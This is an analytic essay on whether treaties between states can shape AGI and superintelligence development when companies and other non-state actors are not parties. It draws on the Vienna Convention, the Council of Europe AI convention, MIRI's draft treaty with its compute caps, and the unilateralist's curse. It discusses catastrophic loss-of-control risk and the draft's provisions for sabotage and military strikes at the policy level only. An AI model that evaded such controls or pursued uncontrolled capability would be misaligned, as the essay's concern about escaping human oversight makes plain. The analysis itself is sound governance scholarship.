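# Can treaties between states shape the development of AGI and superintelligence when non-state actors are not bound?

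## What treaties bind, and who builds advanced AI

A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law on those that have consented to it. Companies build most advanced artificial intelligence. A few of them train the most capable models, while other companies, university groups and loose communities of programmers publish models that anyone can copy and change. None of them can join an ordinary treaty. Yet people continue to propose treaties on AI, and some recent proposals have come from the industry itself. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for treaties on AI safety, according to *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek translation of an article in Foreign Affairs.

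Whether a treaty between states could influence who builds the most powerful AI systems, and how they build them, depends partly on the treaty's legal effect on those who never agreed to it. It also depends on who the builders are, where they work, and whether any government can find them and give them orders.

### How a state becomes bound

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty that came into force in 1980, sets out the rules about treaties. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a legal database, describes it as a codification of customary law, meaning rules that states already followed because they thought the law required it. Its main rules therefore matter even to the United States, which signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it.

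A state usually has to do more than sign a treaty to be bound by it. Under the articles printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), a treaty can provide that signature alone binds, but many treaties require ratification, a separate formal act by which a state establishes its consent, often after a vote in its parliament. The state then normally deposits a document with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. The treaty must also enter into force, either on the date or condition set in its text or, if the text sets none, once every state that negotiated it has consented. Only a state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party. Parties must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

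A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has a lesser duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

The first binding treaty written specifically about AI has been signed but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch government's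 treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed only one, by the EU, which can join alongside states. The United States therefore has almost no obligations under the convention, despite having signed it. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mainly a signal, which gives governments some credit without requiring them to change much at home.

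Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State", meaning a state that is not a party, unless that state consents. To take on an obligation under the treaty itself, a third state must accept it expressly and in writing. A treaty's rule can also bind third states as custom if states generally come to follow it because they believe the law requires it.

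Unlike a state that has withheld its consent, a company cannot become a party to a treaty between states, and the duties in such treaties are ordinarily owed by one state to another. There are exceptions, such as the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which makes individuals answerable to that court for war crimes. But a treaty that limited AI training in the usual way would place duties on the United States or China and none directly on OpenAI or DeepSeek.

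### Not a party, and not reached

A treaty between states could still reach OpenAI or DeepSeek through national law. Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, but it obliges each of them to make the forbidden acts crimes for people and companies under its jurisdiction. If a chemical manufacturer in a member state sells an ingredient of a nerve agent to a buyer it knows wants a weapon, prosecutors can charge it under the national law that implements the convention. The manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that it is not a party to the treaty.

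"Not bound" can mean two things. It can mean that an actor is not a party to the treaty, which is true of every company and private person. It can also mean that the treaty does not reach the actor, because neither the laws that parties pass to apply it nor its effects on trade, chip supply or rivals' expectations change what the actor does. Whether a treaty reaches an actor depends on the facts. A treaty may strongly affect a company in a non-party state if the company's chips come from a party that restricts exports. A gang in a party state may escape the treaty's reach, even though the law fully applies to it, because the police don't know it exists.

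When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation. No company is a party to the convention, but any company that sells AI systems in the EU has to obey the Act. This is evidence that parties to a treaty can apply its principles to companies through their own laws, but not that the convention changed anyone's conduct, since the Act came first and would apply without it.

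If a state never passes the law that a treaty requires, the state is in breach of the treaty, but in many legal systems a company on its territory has broken no rule.

### What the developers are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use much the same definitions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes the full text of a draft treaty. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They expect AGI to arrive first, and want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could take over AI research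 and speed it up.

Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" has a settled test. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) describes both as "still-debated levels of capability" and distinguishes them from recursive self-improvement, a method in which an AI system helps produce a more capable successor, which then does the same. A treaty that simply forbade "AGI" would leave its parties arguing about whether a given model qualified.

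Drafters have looked for something that inspectors can count, and the usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an assessment by more than a hundred experts. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running half the time would need seven or eight months to reach 10²⁶.

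Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of that size, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. They set these limits low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have been illegal under their proposal. They acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Algorithms and data improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold would permit increasingly capable models.

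Training produces a set of weights (also called parameters), hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back after releasing them.

### Who the developers are

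*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018), an article in a journal of the UN's telecommunications agency, was an early attempt to classify who might build advanced AI. It distinguished state actors, corporate actors and rogue actors, which it defined as individuals or groups with no national or corporate agenda. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expected states to race for strategic advantage. Companies already led the research, and the rewards of being first might tempt some of them to compromise on safety. Rogue developers were a concern because nobody would oversee a homemade system. They acknowledged that such developers might lack the resources to build an AGI, but thought it unwise to count on that.

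Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a Benevolent AGI Treaty, to be ratified by every member of the United Nations. Countries would jointly build the world's first and only AGI under a special UN agency, much as several of them built the International Space Station, and share it as a public good. In case countries were not ready to cooperate that closely, they also proposed a watchdog chartered by the treaty, with jurisdiction in every country and the power to shut down unlawful projects, including corporate ones. This is far more power than treaties normally provide, because the agency would act on companies directly instead of through their governments. They thought the watchdog less likely than the joint project, sensibly reasoning that it is easier to bring people together to do something than to create a body that tells everyone else what not to do. Universal ratification would leave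 no state outside the treaty, but it would not eliminate rogue developers, whom they expected to be harder to monitor, "but not impossible".

This division is now too coarse. "Corporate" covers both companies that guard their weights and those that give them away, and "rogue" covers both criminal gangs and curious hobbyists. A government trying to apply a treaty needs to know whether it can find an actor and whether its orders will then have any effect. By those criteria, non-state actors fall into four kinds: frontier companies, open-weight developers, small covert or criminal groups, and individual researchers who move or publish.

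Frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, are the easiest developers to find. They need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and Scher and colleagues list ways for governments to locate them, including sales records, power consumption, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers. They are also legally easy to control, because a host state (the state in whose territory or under whose law a developer, its staff or its data centres operate) can license, inspect, fine or close them. But the host state may not want to. At the end of November 2026, the US Congress had little more than proposals for such limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let the government block models that fail safety tests,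 and a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

Open-weight developers are often companies too, and the same company can keep other models closed. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its best models but has published the weights of a smaller one, gpt-oss-120B. A government can find such a developer and give it orders like any other business, but once the weights are released, those orders achieve little because people in other countries have copies on their own machines. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), which summarises the same expert assessment, notes that open weights make misuse harder to prevent and trace. Volunteer communities are even harder to control. A government can identify some contributors, or the website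 that hosts the files, but there may be no head office to receive an order.

Small covert or criminal groups are subject to the law but ignore it, so a government has to find them before it can make them comply. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cited the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 as a sign of how much chaos a poorly organised group could cause, but the example now looks weak because the US government attributed the attack to North Korea that December. A covert group is easier to detect if it carries out a large training run, which draws a lot of power and needs many chips that someone must have sold. Running or adjusting a downloaded model can take far less of both. Even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

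A government can identify most AI researchers through their employers and publications, but controlling them is harder. It can punish an employee who steals files and require permission before certain technical information goes abroad, but it cannot withdraw a method that has already been published or erase what a researcher knows before they take a job in another country. Much of this knowledge spreads in ordinary ways. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions theft by spies as one way that American know-how reaches Chinese labs, but also blog posts about promising techniques and ideas that spread from house parties in San Francisco. Scher and colleagues are concerned enough about this spread to propose restricting some AI research itself, with interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Researchers would then face treaty-derived limits on what they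 study, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

### The state of the law, and four positions

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI. In October, the Council of Europe convention had only one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would not limit capability or training compute. Scher and colleagues, who are private researchers, have drafted an agreement, but they write that the political will for it does not yet exist. Mutual distrust affects talks between the United States and China, and on 3 December Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, saw little hope of a binding treaty between them on the pace of AI. The dispute is therefore about treaties that states might make, and people who have considered them take four positions.

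The most sceptical view is that these treaties are futile, because whoever stays outside them will keep building and the parties will only slow themselves down. Others answer that governments can impose treaty duties on the companies they host through licences, inspections and penalties, so it hardly matters that no company is a party. A third view is that a treaty can influence even developers it does not govern, by changing what they and their governments expect of one another and by easing rivalry between states. This is roughly the hope of Draper (2020) in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, though he conceded that his proposed treaty "cannot cope with non-state actors". Others think developers must take on duties directly, and this idea has some support within the industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for common standards among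 developers and for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

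## The case that outsiders make such treaties futile

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that a ban on advanced AI would fail. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and that change would then run beyond human control, an event he called the Singularity. If the Singularity can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

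Most objections to AI treaties start with a country that refuses to sign. Vinge expected failure even if all governments were frightened and in agreement, the condition that supporters find hardest to achieve. He did not say whether the "someone else" who would build the machines would be a government that cheats or a private group that no government controls. He also did not explain how a secret builder would get enough computing power, although he thought superhuman machines depended largely on better hardware.

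### Recent versions of the argument

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, several American politicians made a similar argument about China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that if Congress rushed AI rules into law, the United States "will lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that Johnson also ruled out a moratorium on the same grounds.

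Johnson and Cruz worried mainly that the United States would restrain itself while a rival state did not. A treaty that China joined and kept would address their concern, but not Vinge's. China's government has rejected calls to slow down, and a scholar interviewed by CBS News said it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is closer to Vinge. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he considers laws that would make "thinking machines" illegal and warns, "Prohibition alone seldom halts technological diffusion; it may be driven underground or offshore." He adds that lawmakers would struggle to define, in computational terms, when a machine had become too much like a human mind. But he also lists human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as positive examples of red lines, so he doesn't think every prohibition is hopeless, and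 bans may still achieve something even if people usually find ways around them.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei held much of the sceptical view early in 2026. He thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because the recipe for powerful AI was simple and authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped. By September he had partly changed his mind, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) he called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he proposed three steps and thought the last, coordination with authoritarian governments, would be considerably harder than the others. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research itself would slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

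### What the argument assumes

The full sceptical argument combines three premises about facts with two about motives:

1. One success anywhere is enough to endanger or transform the whole world (fact).
2. Building advanced AI gets cheaper, so more people become able to do it (fact).
3. People can easily copy and hide software (fact).
4. The prize is so large that somebody will always want to try (motive).
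5. The people who obey a treaty are the cautious ones, so restraint hands the lead to the reckless (motive).

The sceptic's argument works only if most of these conditions hold at once. If superintelligence remained expensive to build and hard to hide, governments could stop a reckless group however determined it was. Training costs have fallen, and developers cannot recall models they have released, but neither fact alone shows that a small group could match the leading developers.

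Many supporters of a treaty agree that a single superintelligence built outside it would be enough to defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues write that one built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher explains that a system built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the treaty has to cover the whole world. Sceptics accept the same premise but conclude that no treaty can do enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it or after leaving it, and a superintelligence ban with the same record would have failed.

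Supporters dispute the premise about the prize. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are so bad that any leader who understood them would want a treaty. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, also appeals to self-interest, arguing that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip all states of their sovereignty.

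This argument works only if leaders believe it, and in September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The argument also applies mainly to states. The If Anyone Builds It page points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea's leaders want to survive and have territory that other countries can threaten. A private group may have no territory, or may believe that it has solved the safety problem. For anyone who remains unpersuaded, Yudkowsky and Soares propose strict enforcement, including military force if a state persists. An air strike can destroy a known data centre, but it cannot stop a group that nobody has found. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that their book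 argues "far less fully" that a treaty is the best remedy than that the danger is real.

### Does restraint favour the reckless?

Vinge concluded that rules strict enough to make a superhuman system safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. Sceptics apply the same reasoning to treaties, arguing that restraint puts the parties at a disadvantage to outsiders.

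The argument is strongest when restraint is voluntary. If every developer can choose whether to slow down, the least worried take the lead because the most worried slow down most. But a law can cover every developer in a country. If the United States and China both enforced a limit on training, it would stop their careless companies as well as their careful ones. The remaining developers would be in other countries or in hiding. They might be more reckless on average, but most would start well behind and could take the lead only by catching up while the limit lasted.

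Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which the NATO countries and China agree to limit training compute, while some states with much less capability stay outside. One of these states then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends letting parties withdraw at four months' notice, which should give them time to stay ahead. He also thinks a realistic chance of a non-signatory overtaking the parties might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", a narrow ground on which the Vienna Convention lets a party leave a treaty.

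An exit clause should reassure a government that fears falling behind. It offers less reassurance to someone who thinks one success is enough, because parties that use it start racing again. The clause also helps only if the parties notice the rival project in time. They would probably notice a state building a data centre on the scale of a power station, but a covert group might give no warning.

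### The unilateralist's curse

A treaty could also fail because of well-meaning outsiders. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some risky step alone. Each person estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is harmful, most people may see this, but one person who is too optimistic may still take it. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain such a person. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

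Let *N* be the number of actors able to take a harmful step, and *p* the probability that any one of them wrongly decides to take it. Each actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that each actor capable of building superintelligence has a 2% chance of doing so despite a ban.

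| Capable actors | All hold back | At least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% |
| 500 | 0.004% | over 99.9% |

The 2% is an illustration, since nobody has measured it. To keep the overall risk at 10% with 500 capable actors, each actor's chance of going ahead would have to be about 1 in 4,700.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and watch one another. If they all shared a single judgement, the risk would be 2% whether there were 5 of them or 500. If their judgements were partly shared, the risk would fall between 2% and the figure for independent actors. Rivalry can instead raise the risk, because a developer who sees a competitor start may decide to go ahead too. The calculation also uses the same *p* for every actor and leaves out time. If 2% is the risk per year, five actors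 over ten years produce the same 64% risk as fifty actors in one year.

The same formula also supports having a treaty. A treaty that kept the number of capable actors at 5 instead of 50 would cut the risk from 64% to 10%, even without guaranteeing that all 5 would comply. But reducing the number from 500 to 400 would leave the risk above 99.9%. Treaties that limit the spread of capability are therefore much more useful while few actors have it. Persuading or deterring the remaining actors also helps. With 50 actors, halving *p* to 1% lowers the risk to about 40%, almost exactly as much as halving the number of actors.

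Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors can avoid the unilateralist's curse by deferring to laws or other institutions that decide for the whole group. They note that national laws may only shift the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to permit it. This is an argument for international rules. But they also describe the opposite problem, in which one participant can block something that needs everyone's agreement, such as a treaty that takes effect only after all signatories ratify it. If each of the 193 UN members had an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 98%. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's Benevolent AGI Treaty, which they wanted every UN member to ratify, would face this problem. A treaty among the few states that host the leading developers would avoid it,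 but would leave more states outside.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support their caution, since mavericks who ignored their contemporaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. Even if lone actors have done more good than harm on average, that is not very reassuring when a single failure could be irreversible.

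### Preventing and influencing

Even if somebody will eventually build superintelligence, a treaty could change when they build it, how many others can build it, and how much care they take. Vinge doubted that superintelligence could be prevented, but he left open the possibility of influencing it. Later in the same essay, he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so make events less harmful than they might be. He warned that the right nudge might not be obvious.

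Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. The risk of people losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A treaty could improve these practices among the developers it reaches, which would reduce the number of dangerous models even if some developers escaped it.

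Delay might be useful too. Scher says a plan to race ahead of China would leave the leading companies only a couple of months to solve any remaining safety problems. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has gone eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war, and think that eighty years without superintelligence might be long enough.

A sceptic can reply that delay is worthless if nobody uses it well, and harmful if the last developer still working is the worst one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a careful developer's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a reckless developer's a 60% chance. Without a treaty, the careful developer builds its system first. With one, the careful developer stops, and the treaty has a probability *q* of also holding back the reckless one until the technology is safe. The risk under the treaty is then (1 − *q*)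 × 60%, which is below 20% only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If *q* were one-half, the treaty would raise the risk to 30%.

The answer changes if careful developers are hardly safer than reckless ones. With risks of 90% and 95%, the treaty is worth having if *q* is more than about 5%. People who trust the leading companies therefore have more reason to fear a treaty that might not stop outsiders than people who expect every developer to fail. This may partly explain why Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible while they slow down, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop. The calculation leaves out safety research done during the delay, which could make even a reckless developer's system less dangerous.

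Treaty supporters concede that they have limited time. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence "if implemented today", but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. They first published it in November 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since. Finke likewise acknowledges that a limit on compute would not pause progress. As algorithms and training data improved, a dangerous project would need fewer chips and become easier to hide, and more actors could run one. The length of any delay would therefore depend heavily on enforcing the research limits that Scher and colleagues propose, and research is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

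## The case that governments can carry treaty duties into the companies they host

Governments can find frontier companies through their offices, bank accounts, electricity contracts and staff tax records, and can write to their chief executives when they want them to stop. Many supporters of treaties therefore aren't much troubled that OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot sign one. The United States and China can sign, then pass laws that make the treaty's limits compulsory for every company on their territory.

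### From the treaty to the company

Governments have passed treaty duties on to companies since the 1990s under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In Article I, each state promises never to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons, and Article VII requires it to extend the ban to people and companies through its criminal law. A paper by the OPCW, which administers the convention, quotes model wording for the national statute. Part of that wording repeats Article I almost word for word, but with "No person shall" in place of the states' promise. Once a parliament passes such a statute, companies have a legal duty of their own.

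Officials then need a way to check whether companies comply. India's bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, required anyone engaged in relevant activities to register with the government. A national authority would check companies' declarations and coordinate visits by OPCW inspectors, and offenders would face penalties. Many of the chemicals have legitimate uses, so governments usually let companies make them within declared limits or under a licence and ban only the weapons.

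A treaty on AI could take the same route by obliging its parties to limit training compute. Each party's legislature would then pass a statute forbidding the largest training runs and requiring a licence for smaller ones. Inspectors would visit data centres, and a regulator or court would fine, close or prosecute a company that broke the rules.

National courts would also help decide how far the treaty reached. US prosecutors used the American chemical weapons statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, because Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime.

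### What existing clauses require

Several international agreements make states responsible for controlling private actors, but they demand different amounts of control.

| Instrument | Operative words | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" | License its companies' space activities and keep watching them |
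| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" | Ban the weapons and act to make the ban work |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | "Prohibit natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" | Pass criminal law against people and companies |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), paragraph 2 | "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws which prohibit any non-State actor" | Outlaw private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
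| Council of Europe AI convention (2024), Article 3 | "other appropriate measures" | Address the risks from private actors by a method of its choice |

The duty in the Biological Weapons Convention covers a state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). "Prevent" requires more than "prohibit", because a state could pass a law and never enforce it, but it probably doesn't require a state to guarantee success. When Bosnia sued Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice in 2007 read the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all means reasonably available. By that reading, a government that used all those means to stop a secret laboratory would have met its duty even if the laboratory succeeded. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it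 would not reassure anyone who thinks a single superintelligence would be fatal.

The Outer Space Treaty may be the closest model for commercial AI, since it allows for private activity. It also makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. If SpaceX breaks the treaty's rules, the United States can't excuse itself by saying it did not control the company. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give the US government a strong reason to know what OpenAI and Anthropic were training.

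Resolution 1540 is a decision of the UN Security Council, not a treaty. The Council adopted it under the part of the UN Charter that allows binding decisions, so it applies to every UN member, including states that never joined the weapons conventions. A similar resolution on AI could extend a treaty's rules to states that had not joined the treaty. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto such a resolution, including the two that host the leading developers.

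The Council of Europe's AI convention is much looser. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, parties can either apply the principles or take different measures, and they must declare which they have chosen. The convention also leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, which would exclude much of the work of training a new frontier model. In October 2026 it still lacked the ratifications needed to enter into force.

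### When a state answers for a company

A state is not automatically responsible when a company it hosts breaks a treaty's limits. The usual guide is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Under them, private conduct is generally not attributed to the state. A company's conduct is attributed to the state if the company exercises governmental authority, such as by running a prison, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state is also responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

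Courts apply the test of control strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for their abuses. Subsidies, cheap electricity and defence contracts would therefore not normally make a government responsible for a company's training run, but a ministry's order to carry out the run would. A government would probably also become responsible if it took over a forbidden model and used it, much as Iran became responsible for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran after its leaders endorsed what militants had begun.

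A state can also be at fault for its own failure to act. Under the duty of due diligence, it must take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm to other countries from activities under its jurisdiction, whoever carries them out. In an early case, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

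The International Court of Justice took up the same duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change and described the standard of diligence as stringent. A state may break international law by failing to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit a company's emissions, even though the emissions themselves are not acts of the state. The Court said that granting fossil-fuel exploration licences or subsidies could also be wrongful. Because the duty rests partly on customary law, it also applies to states outside the climate treaties.

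By analogy, a country that let a company build a dangerous AI system without any oversight might already be in breach of its duties, even without an AI treaty. But the opinion is not binding, and the Court could rely on decades of environmental law and a scientific consensus about what emissions do. Experts disagree widely about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, so a government could say it had reasonably judged the risk to be small. A treaty would make that defence harder by specifying what diligence required. If the parties had agreed to stop every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a state that licensed a larger one would struggle to argue that it had been diligent.

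### Two drafts for AI

Miotti drafted an early treaty along these lines in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), while working at Conjecture, an AI company. States would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, states would have to make developers show that they followed suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and information security. Governments would also have to rehearse stopping a training run in an emergency. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released after training it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti left most of the enforcement system, including an international agency, for states to negotiate later.

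The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the same ceiling for new training but is far more detailed. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, wording also used in the Biological Weapons Convention. Later articles require parties to limit training, gather chips into monitored sites, track the production of new chips and restrict research. Existing models would remain legal because many people have copies, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

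MIRI has also published a version with different institutions. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, a council of 15 states decides most questions by majority vote. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

Larkfield, a hypothetical American developer, illustrates how the second version would affect a company. It owns 2,000 H100 chips and wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Under Scher and colleagues' efficiency assumptions, the run would last about two and a half weeks.

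Larkfield would come under the agreement well before it started training. Parties must place every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Larkfield could keep its chips, and perhaps leave them where they were, but the US government would have to register their location, type and, where possible, serial numbers with the agreement's Coalition Technical Body. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing.

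If Larkfield applied to train its model, the American regulator would have to refuse because the training run would be three times the legal limit. No official would need to decide whether the model was dangerous. The Technical Body can authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to a veto by the United States or China, but Larkfield wants to train a general-purpose model.

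Suppose Larkfield came back with a plan for 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal with approval. It would have to disclose all its training code and data, and an estimate of the compute, through the US government. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data centre, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. If Larkfield's engineers had invented an algorithm that halved the compute they needed, the inspectors would refuse again. They might also report the company, since research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train can be illegal under the draft. In MIRI's other version, the run is approved if the international agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days.

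Larkfield might try to escape monitoring by dividing its chips among several buildings, but the draft forbids splitting up clusters for that purpose. Sending the chips abroad would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and exports to a non-party state would normally be refused. If Larkfield trained the model in secret, any employee who reported it would have legal protection, whatever their contract said about confidentiality.

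The draft is vaguer about how Larkfield's directors would be punished if inspectors caught them. Each party must create or empower an agency that can impose penalties severe enough to deter violations, but the draft does not specify a fine or a prison sentence. One country might therefore jail an executive for something that another treated as a minor offence. As a precedent for deterrent penalties, Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and imprisonment.

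The draft has a larger gap if the US government sides with Larkfield. China could complain, but the council can act only by consensus, so the United States could apparently block a formal finding against itself. China could then withdraw, or use the article allowing "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes. The draft therefore gives detailed procedures for controlling a company whose government cooperates, but its means of dealing with an uncooperative government are very dangerous.

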